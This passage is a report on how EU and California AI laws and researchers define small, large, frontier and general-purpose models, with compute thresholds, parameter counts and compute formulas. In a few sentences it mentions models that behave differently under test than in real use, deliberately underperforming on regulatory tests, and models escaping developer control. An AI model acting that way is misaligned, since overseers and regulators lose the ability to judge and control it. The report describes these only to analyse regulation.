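# How AI laws define small, large, frontier and general-purpose models

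## Why AI laws sort models by size

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in the European Union and several US states reserve their strictest duties for a small group of models. The laws use terms such as "general-purpose", "frontier" and "large" for these models, and define each one. Most of the definitions depend on size, especially the amount of arithmetic used to train the model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training takes so many of them that lawmakers write the totals as powers of ten.

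Compute thresholds differ between laws. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's official text of *Article 51*, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore be presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but would not count as a frontier model in California.

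### What a model is and what a FLOP counts

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a plan for combining them. Training sets the parameters' values. In the first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model guess each token from the ones before it. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made those guesses less wrong. The total amount of arithmetic is the model's training compute. It rises with the number of parameters, because each token then takes more arithmetic, and with the number of tokens.

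Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but is not yet very useful as an assistant. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

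Running a finished model to answer requests, called inference, also takes computation. A single answer takes very little compared with training, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, points out that answering hundreds of millions of users can take far more in total than training did. The EU and California thresholds don't count inference compute.

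A FLOP total counts the operations performed, but people often confuse it with FLOP per second, the measure of speed that chip makers advertise. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that rate for a week, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the model in the example above would take about 20,000 of these chips three months, and longer in practice, because chips seldom reach their advertised speed.

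### Why a law needs a line at all

Meeting the duties takes money and staff. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. In the EU, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for all general-purpose models: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Developers of models in the systemic-risk tier must also assess risks and report incidents. A university group with one small research model would struggle to meet all these duties, and regulators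 would have trouble reading the reports from thousands of such groups.

Lawmakers are also concerned about harms that only a capable model could cause. SB 53 covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. In these scenarios, a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The obvious approach would be to identify the models that can do these things and regulate those.

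The first difficulty with that test is that developers can only examine a model once it exists. By then, a leading system built from scratch has cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A law that applies only at that point is also too late to require some precautions, such as guarding the model against theft during training.

Forecasting a model's abilities is of limited help because they can appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, but at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP the scores jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. They may be right, but for many purposes, such as getting a sum right or carrying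 out a cyberattack, what matters is whether the model fully succeeds.

Even a finished model is hard to judge. Small changes in a question's wording can shift a benchmark score. Red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour, is more thorough, but it is slow and two teams may reach different conclusions. Neither method can prove that an ability is absent. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each.

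Lawmakers in other fields use thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. US law treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important, and the EU puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. A compute threshold applies the same kind of rule to training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model.

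### Four things a law can measure

Parameters are the oldest measure of a model's size and the easiest to count. A threshold based on parameters reflects the size of the finished model but not how much data went into training it. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each piece of text, can also have a very high count without being correspondingly capable. Developers can also prune parameters from a trained model with little loss in performance.

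A training-compute threshold reflects both parameters and data, and it tracks capability fairly well among models built by similar methods. However, it does not account for better algorithms and captures little of the effect of later improvements. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar steps can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while using a small fraction of the compute.

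A law can set a financial threshold based on the cost of a model or the income of its developer. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used cost. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, its initial definition covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. SB 53 uses income for its heavier duties. A financial threshold shows which developers can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous their models are. Bommasani and colleagues warn against sorting developers by general business measures, because small firms such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can build very influential models, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

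A capability threshold measures what worries lawmakers, or at least comes closest to it. For the reasons above, however, it cannot be applied both early and with certainty. A developer could also try to avoid regulation by training a model to do badly on the test that triggers it.

The laws combine these criteria. SB 53 uses compute to identify models, then revenue to single out the developers with the highest revenue. The EU infers capability from compute, but the Commission can also place a model below the compute threshold in the stricter tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

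### Covering too much and missing too much

Any threshold can cover harmless models (over-inclusive) or miss dangerous ones (under-inclusive), and most do both.

When a law covers too many models, developers pay for audits and reports on models that pose no catastrophic risk, which Michelle Lopes Maldonado calls a "compliance tax" in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The regulator also has to divide its attention among more models. The problem tends to grow, because a fixed threshold catches more models as training runs get bigger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected a median of 165 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and it is unlikely that all of them will be close to the most capable models of their day.

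The clearest case of under-inclusion comes from chemistry. Researchers had MegaSyn, a model that designs molecules for new drugs, look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Specialised models like this can need so little training compute that no practical threshold would catch them. Most are also too narrow to count as general-purpose or foundation models, so the EU and California laws would not cover them even with a lower compute threshold.

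Raising the size threshold means a law covers fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. The right threshold depends on what happens to models above it. Covering some harmless models does little harm if the law requires only a notice to the regulator and a round of testing, but does much more if the law bans those models or requires a licence.

Lawmakers must also choose whether to define a frontier model in words or by a number. In ordinary speech, a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. That is roughly what lawmakers mean, and the definition stays current as the technology advances, but it is vague. A developer in the middle of the field cannot tell whether the law applies until a regulator or a court decides. A threshold such as 10^26 arithmetic operations removes that doubt, but it measures the computation used to train a model, which matters to lawmakers only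 as a sign of how capable the model is. An ordinary model of some later year could pass the threshold and legally count as "frontier", while a much better one trained with less computation would not.

Both legal systems try to keep their compute thresholds in line with the most advanced models. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models, and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. SB 53 relies on a compute threshold alone, but requires a state department to recommend each year whether to change it so that it still fits models at the frontier.

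### The 2024 case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford wrote the fullest defence of training compute thresholds after governments had begun to adopt them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used 10^26 operations, and the EU was settling on 10^25.

Heim and Koessler start from scaling laws, the patterns researchers had found linking training compute to a model's error in predicting text. More compute lowers error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. They grant that none of these relationships is exact, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still support using it because a developer can calculate it cheaply, and can estimate it before training from the planned design and the amount of data. The company renting out the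 chips can also check the figure without seeing the model's design. And cutting compute to stay under a threshold normally means accepting a weaker model.

A compute threshold also separates developers by how much they can spend. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming optimistic rental prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold at either level exempts start-ups and universities, though less so each year, since the computing a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years.

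Their "first-pass ranking" of possible measures, which records the two authors' judgement and not an experiment, includes these three:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |

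From this they conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter to identify models that need a closer look, and that capability tests should then be used to decide which safeguards each one needs. They compare this to how US environmental regulators first check whether a contaminant at a site exceeds a set concentration, and only then carry out a full risk assessment. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take the same position and advise against basing high-stakes decisions directly on a compute figure.

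Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected that same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. Heim and Koessler replied that her objection overlooked the limited role they intended for the threshold. They agreed that the relation could weaken, but expected this to happen gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust the threshold.

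Lawmakers' advisers have largely continued to support the idea of a filter. Bommasani and colleagues concluded in 2025 that compute should not be used alone and works best, if at all, as an easy first screen. They also judged thresholds by how early a developer can know whether a model meets them, how easily anyone can measure this and whether outsiders can check the result. Under SB 53, the state must consider much the same three criteria whenever it reviews the law's definitions.

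The link between training compute and capability has held up less well. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argued that extra inference compute could make a model below a training-compute threshold as capable as models above it. In December 2026, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

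When a law uses a size threshold as a first filter, including too many models is easy to correct because later tests can clear the harmless ones. But if those tests apply only to models above the threshold, they will miss a dangerous model below it.

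## What developers, researchers and standards bodies mean by small, large and frontier

Lawmakers borrowed most of their words for AI models from researchers and companies, who had never agreed on what the words meant. The meanings have also shifted as models have grown. In 2019 OpenAI used the label "Large" for a model that some researchers would now call tiny.

### "Large" language models

That model was one of four versions of GPT-2, an early text generator. OpenAI released them during 2019, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026): Small, with 124 million parameters, then Medium (355 million), Large (774 million) and XL (1.5 billion). GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion in 2022. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) with up to 1.6 trillion parameters,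 about a thousand times as many as GPT-2 XL.

Researchers have called almost all of these "large language models". *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024) applies the term to GPT-3, GPT-2 and even GPT-1, which had 117 million parameters. *Navigating LLM Ethics* (2024) starts the range even lower, at "tens of millions" of parameters. *LLMs4All* (2025) starts it in the billions and describes the definition as evolving.

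*A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) sets a much higher minimum, but the figure varies within the paper. The abstract gives "tens or hundreds of billions" of parameters as an example of large, a later passage gives hundreds of billions, and a footnote sets the survey's working minimum at 10 billion. According to the same footnote, researchers have no formal consensus on a minimum because a model's ability also depends on its training data and total compute. *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2023) applies the 10-billion minimum, which excludes GPT-2, from 2019, and makes Google's T5, from the same year, the first large language model.

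Zhao and colleagues wanted the word "large" to mark a change in what models could do. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which GPT-2 did badly, and they thought such abilities justified a separate name. But they also warned that a large language model is not necessarily more capable than a small one, and that some large models may lack these abilities. By their count, the number of new papers with "large language model" in the title or abstract rose from 0.4 a day to 8.6 after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

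Anna Rogers and Sasha Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, propose ignoring parameter count and calling a model large if its developers pretrained it on at least a billion tokens of text, a threshold they call necessarily arbitrary. The model must also be able to generate text, and people must be able to reuse what it has learned for other tasks. By this rule TinyBERT is a large language model with only 4.4 million parameters, because its developers trained it on the same 3.3 billion tokens as the much bigger BERT. One advantage for anyone writing definitions is that a developer cannot make a model stop being "large" by compressing it. But the rule excludes hardly any modern language model, so lawmakers cannot use it to identify the few they worry about.

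### Research cut-offs for "small"

Researchers' upper limits for "small" differ by a factor of about a hundred. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) sets the limit at a few hundred million parameters. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) treats five models of 70 million to 410 million parameters as broad coverage of the small range. *Less Is More* (2026), on running a model inside a mobile app, puts the usual limit at 3 billion, and *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) uses 7 billion. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, goes up to about 20 billion. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) cites one group of researchers who go up to 30 billion.

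Many of these limits come from hardware. Sood and Savelka explain this most clearly. At the usual precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 3 billion parameters needs 6 to 7 gigabytes of memory. Many current phones and laptop graphics chips have 8 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the operating system and the model's working memory. A model with 4 billion parameters would use all 8 gigabytes. They therefore draw a line at about 3 billion parameters and call the models below it "tiny", to separate them from the looser group that other researchers call small. GPT-2 Large is well below that line.

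A limit of this kind is absolute and easy to check, but it holds only for a given device and a given way of storing the numbers. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory needed, so a model with 4 billion parameters shrinks from about 8 gigabytes to 4 and then fits on the device. Some newer phones also have 12 or 16 gigabytes of memory. The German limit is higher partly because the researchers had high-end laptops and workstations in mind.

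Other researchers define "small" by comparison. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* reports a rule that small models are 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest of their time. When GPT-3 was the largest, that meant roughly 2 billion to 18 billion parameters. Measured against Li's largest model, it means 16 billion to 160 billion, so a model almost as big as GPT-3 would now be small. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) gives no numbers and calls a model small only in relation to another model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (2024) defines a small model as one big enough to show the abilities a specialised task needs, but no bigger than the available equipment can handle. Under that definition, the same model could count as small on a hospital's own server but not on a nurse's phone.

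These researchers wanted to know which models would run cheaply, privately or without a network connection. If a law exempted "small" models as these researchers use the word, the exemption would depend on memory and convenience, which are only loosely related to what a model can do.

### Mini, nano, Flash and Small

Companies also sell models under names that suggest size. OpenAI has mini and nano versions, Google has Flash and Flash-Lite, and the French company Mistral has Small and Large. Customers can tell from the names which product in a range is likely to be cheaper and faster, but not how many parameters it has. For closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, the number is usually secret too. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number is secret for most current frontier models.

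Ivica Nikolić of the National University of Singapore developed a way to estimate a language model's minimum size from its outputs (*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, 2026). Bigger models memorise more of the texts that are widespread on the internet, so the test gives a model fragments from 37 famous works, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and counts how often it supplies the right next word.

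Nikolić first ran the test on 19 open-weight models of known size and combined each model's scores into a single index, z. Size in billions of parameters was roughly 41 × e^(0.62z), so each extra point on the index corresponded to a model nearly twice as big. Nikolić checked the formula by predicting each model's size from the other 18, and every prediction was within a factor of two. For a closed model, the minimum is either half the formula's estimate or the size of the largest known model it clearly outscores, whichever is higher.

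The figures are minimums because a closed model may be a mixture-of-experts model, and such models tend to score like smaller models on this test. The method underestimated the size of all 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models it was tested on, giving minimums between 11% and 86% of the true size.

| Product | Parameters (billions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | at least 2 | Estimate |
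| GPT-5.4 mini | at least 12 | Estimate |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 | Known |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | at least 49 | Estimate |
| GPT-5.4 | at least 111 | Estimate |
| Mistral Large, November 2024 | 124 | Known |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | at least 124 | Estimate |
| Gemini 3 Flash | at least 405 | Estimate |
| Mistral Large, December 2025 | 675 | Known |

Within one company's range, model names follow size. Nikolić's minimums rank each generation of products in the order their developers sell them, although the method does not depend on that order. The names are of very little use for comparing size between companies. Flash-Lite, one of Google's lightest products, appears to be at least as big as the model that Mistral sold as Large in late 2024. Mistral's Large model then grew more than fivefold in about a year and kept its name. Mistral Small has 24 billion parameters, which exceeds all but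 the loosest of the fixed limits in the research definitions of "small" given above.

Outsiders still cannot measure these products well enough to apply a legal limit. Li estimated sizes differently, by asking models about 1,300 facts, from common knowledge to very obscure details. A model cannot work out such facts, so it has to store them, which takes parameters. According to Nikolić, Li's method put OpenAI's mini model at 137 billion parameters. A minimum of 12 billion is consistent with that estimate, but it does not show by itself whether the model falls within the loosest research limits for "small", which are 20 billion and 30 billion parameters. Li reports that the method's 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

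### Small models that beat older large ones

Some small models now outscore much larger models from a few years ago on some tests. Sood and Savelka fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. It got 90.8% right on HellaSwag, a test that gives the start of an everyday scene and asks which of four continuations makes sense. That beat the published scores of GPT-3, which is about 100 times larger, and PaLM, which is about 320 times larger. It also beat both on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects.

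The comparison was uneven because Sood and Savelka had trained their model on nearly 40,000 HellaSwag examples, while GPT-3 and PaLM had seen a few at most. They had also replaced the part of their model that writes text with one that only ranks the four answers. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.4%, or 44.6% when the researchers read off its answers in another way. The result therefore shows that a tiny model trained for one task can beat an older generalist model at that task, but not that the tiny model is more capable overall.

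Broader evidence shows the same pattern for reasoning but not for knowledge. Li cites research in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tests. Li looked for the same trend in factual recall across 100 open-weight models with known release dates and found no clear improvement over time among models of equal size. Better training methods apparently let a smaller model reason as well as an older, larger one, but not store many more facts. Parameter count is thus a better guide to how much a model remembers than to how well it solves problems. The gap in knowledge may matter less in practice, since a model with access to a search engine can look up facts it has not stored.

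### Four definitions of "frontier"

"Frontier" has a shorter history. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, dates its move from research into policy to July 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a proposal for regulating the most advanced models. The paper defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and evading human control.

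"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It uses "could" so that some precautions start before anyone knows for certain what a model can do. It excludes narrow systems, such as models that design toxic molecules, on the grounds that more targeted rules would suit them better. The paper also acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for regulation. Some co-authors preferred to define a frontier model as one that pushes beyond existing capabilities, because a regulator could then decide which models to cover without first judging how dangerous each one is.

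Later definitions mostly took the second approach and compared models with each other. Twenty days after the paper came out, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum adopted this definition to decide which companies can join, and deliberately made it broader than the current state of the art so that more of them could take part.

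The voluntary commitments companies made around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 have no such allowance for age. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The EU's AI Act uses similar wording for its stricter tier.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, also uses a 12-month period, but in a different form. It counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its results across a wide range of benchmarks are at most 12 months behind the best. A "system" here includes the software around a model, such as the tools it can use.

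OpenAI's o3 shows how far these definitions differ in practice. It came out in April 2025 and was one of the strongest models available in June 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it that August.

| Definition | Was o3 a frontier model in June 2025? | Is it one in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Only if it could have had dangerous capabilities | Same test, though society's defences may have improved |
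| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | No, since August 2026 at the latest |
| Seoul commitments | Yes | No, since August 2025 at the latest |
| Brundage and colleagues | Yes | No, since August 2026 at the latest |

Taken literally, the Seoul wording is very narrow. The commitments apply only to frontier models and systems, so a company whose best model was the second most capable would have made no commitment about it. The 16 companies on AGORA's list include IBM, Samsung and the South Korean company Naver. The signatories presumably read the phrase more loosely, but the text does not specify how loosely.

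The Forum's definition and the auditing proposal classify o3 the same way but can differ on other models. A new model that only equals the best model of a year ago passes the auditing proposal's test but fails the Forum's, which requires it to outperform the older model. The Forum compares a model only with widely deployed ones, so a stronger model that a company keeps for its own staff does not stop other companies' models from counting as frontier. The Forum also accepts tests of high-risk capabilities, so a model with ordinary general scores could qualify through exceptional hacking ability, for example. Brundage and colleagues concede that their definition misses such models and suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could cover them.

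They also see a weakness in any limit based on time. If progress slows, the best scores of a year ago are close to today's, so a model has to be nearly the best to count, whereas faster progress means the same 12 months include models far weaker than the leaders. The workload of a regulator using this test would rise and fall with the pace of research.

For a safety law, the more serious problem is that an old model can drop out of the category without becoming any safer. Rijo reports that OpenAI classed the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology, a level that the company's own safety policy treats as a serious risk. By December 2026 better models had been on the market for more than a year, so GPT-5 was no longer a frontier model under the Forum's definition, although its knowledge of biology had not changed. Comparing models with each other is a good way to decide which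 new releases to examine first, since people understand those least, but a bad way to decide when a developer's duties should end.

The 2023 definition avoids that problem because it depends on what a model could do rather than on its rank. Anderljung and colleagues did expect models to leave the category over time, but for reasons connected to risk, such as better defences against misuse. The drawback is that someone has to judge how dangerous a model could be, possibly before it exists. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues consider several ways to simplify that judgement, including a compute threshold, and find none fully satisfying.

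### Foundation models and general-purpose models

Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021. Rogers and Luccioni point out that the definition requires broad training data but does not specify how much data or how large a model. The term is also broader than "large language model" because it covers models of images or proteins.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested calling training data "broad" if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. By that test, a large collection of web pages would qualify but a set of weather records would not. They doubted that this was precise enough for regulators, who might do better to list types of model, or behaviours such as answering questions competently on many topics. President Biden's 2023 order was more direct. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" required at least tens of billions of parameters,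 according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

"General-purpose" has much the same meaning in everyday use, and Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" only because the draft EU law was already using it. The OECD, the standards organisations ISO and IEC, and the US standards agency NIST all define an AI system in general terms, as a machine-based or engineered system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. None of these definitions specifies a size, so they cover both a spam filter and GPT-5.

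"Frontier" is the most clearly relative of these terms, because every definition of it above except the 2023 one depends on what other models can do. "Small" and "large" are relative in ordinary use and become absolute only when someone attaches a figure, such as 3 billion parameters or a billion tokens, chosen to suit their own purpose. "Foundation" and "general-purpose" describe how widely people can use a model, whatever its size. "Mini", "nano" and "Flash" are marketing terms, useful mainly for comparing one company's products. A law with a fixed limit therefore has to set its own number and explain how to measure a model against it.

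## How parameters and training compute are counted

US and EU rules have both used parameter counts to describe large models. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the minimum for "dual-use foundation models" at tens of billions of parameters. The EU's AI Act gives a much lower figure in recital 98, part of the law's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, a model should normally count as general enough for the "general-purpose" category if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Self-supervision means learning from unlabelled data, as a language model does when it predicts the next token.

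President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The recital still matters because the European Commission derived a compute threshold from it.

A language model's parameter count depends on whether it includes the embeddings. These are the table at the start of the model that holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary and, often, a second table at the end that turns the result back into a token. Researchers often leave embeddings out of a model's size. The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open-source models, gives both counts. Its smallest model, labelled 0.9B, has 1.078 billion parameters in total but only 0.881 billion in what the report calls the backbone, which appears to be everything except the embeddings. The model therefore reaches recital 98's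 figure of one billion only by the total count. In the family's largest model, with 379 billion parameters, the two counts differ by less than 1%.

"Tens of billions" is looser still, since it could start at 10 billion or at 20 billion.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual estimate of training compute combines the number of parameters with the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

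C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) derived the rule for the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

The 6 is the sum of 2 and 4. In the forward pass, the model processes each token by multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. In the backward pass, the training algorithm goes through the layers in reverse to calculate how to adjust each parameter. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second result is needed for the calculations in earlier layers. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so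 together they add 4N per token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the same figures.

As an example, take a model with 1 billion parameters that processes 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^9 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^23 FLOP

Doubling either the parameters or the training tokens would double the total training compute. Repeated text counts each time, because each pass repeats the arithmetic.

The value of D depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), another technical report, puts its model's training data at 12.5 trillion tokens. The same text would have come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared, because the model's own tokenizer can merge several words into one token. Training on fewer tokens takes less arithmetic, so the developer can properly report the lower compute total. But an outsider who knew only the amount of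 training text could easily overestimate the compute by a fifth.

The rule also omits some of the work. For each token, a transformer looks back at the tokens before it, a step called attention, and the cost of this grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula for the forward pass is

2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

where the width is the number of values the model uses to represent a token inside its layers. They dropped the second term because it is small as long as the width is much greater than one-twelfth of the context length. In a standard transformer with a width of 7,000, the term is negligible for texts of a few hundred tokens. At 84,000 tokens it is as large as the first term, so the simple rule misses half of the arithmetic. Developers now train some models on texts of up to a million tokens.

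The European Commission adopted the rule in 2025 but changed this condition, apparently by mistake. A footnote in its guidelines says that the formula works if the number of parameters, rather than the width, is well above one-twelfth of the context length. A model with a billion parameters would pass that test with any context shorter than about 12 billion tokens, so developers could not use the test to tell when the estimate is too low.

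### How a billion parameters became 10^23 FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the AI Act. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission needed a simple test for "general-purpose". Recital 98 of the Act refers to a billion parameters and a "large amount of data", but does not specify how much data that is. The Commission replaced both criteria with a single compute figure.

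To choose the figure, it estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters each. It did not name them.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training data or chip time | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B (images) | 1 | 200,000 chip-hours | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| C | 0.6 | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D | 1.5 | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
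| E | 1.7 | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F | 2.5 | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G | 2.6 | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| H | 1 | 370,000 chip-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |

The Commission concluded that 10^23 FLOP was typical for a model of about a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. A model trained with more compute than this should normally count as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. In effect, the Commission took "a large amount of data" to mean about 17 trillion tokens for a model with exactly a billion parameters.

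The table also shows that the new test only loosely follows the old one. Model A has the most parameters of the eight but the least compute, and it is the only one below 10^23 FLOP. Model C has fewer than a billion parameters but is above the threshold because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text as model A. The smallest K2-Horizon model processed about 5.6 trillion tokens in its main training stages, which many people would call a large amount of data, yet it is well under the threshold. Its training compute is about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP if N is its total parameter count.

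The figure also depended on which models the Commission looked at. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. A model with a billion parameters would reach that threshold if trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The draft's examples included several models below 10^23 from universities and non-profit research groups. The Commission then decided these were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover, removed them and raised the threshold tenfold.

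Model H's figure looks too high. By the 6ND rule, a model with a billion parameters would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, three times as many as any other model in the table. The Commission estimated the figure from chip time, assuming that the chips ran at half their top speed. They probably ran slower than that or spent part of the time on other work. Six of the other seven models are at or above 10^23 FLOP, so the error, if it is one, does not undermine the choice of threshold.

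### Total and active parameters

The Commission offers the 6ND formula only for "some dense" language models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of parameters, called experts. Different tokens go to different experts, so training adjusts all of the parameters over time. The total parameter count includes every parameter, while the active count includes only those that process a given token.

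Training compute depends on the number of active parameters. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens. The dense model has 8.59 billion parameters and took about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The mixture-of-experts model has nearly four times as many parameters, 32.14 billion, but only 3.83 billion are active. It took about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the compute of the dense model.

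A law that relies on parameters therefore has to specify which count it means. The 2023 order covered models that "contain" tens of billions of parameters, which suggests the total. On that reading, the mixture-of-experts model from LLM-jp was big enough for the definition and the dense one was not, although training the dense one took more computation. (A model also had to be capable of dangerous tasks to meet the order's definition, and nothing suggests that either of these is.)

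Using the wrong count in the 6ND formula can put a model in the wrong legal tier. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, describe a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, which they pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The two possible calculations are:

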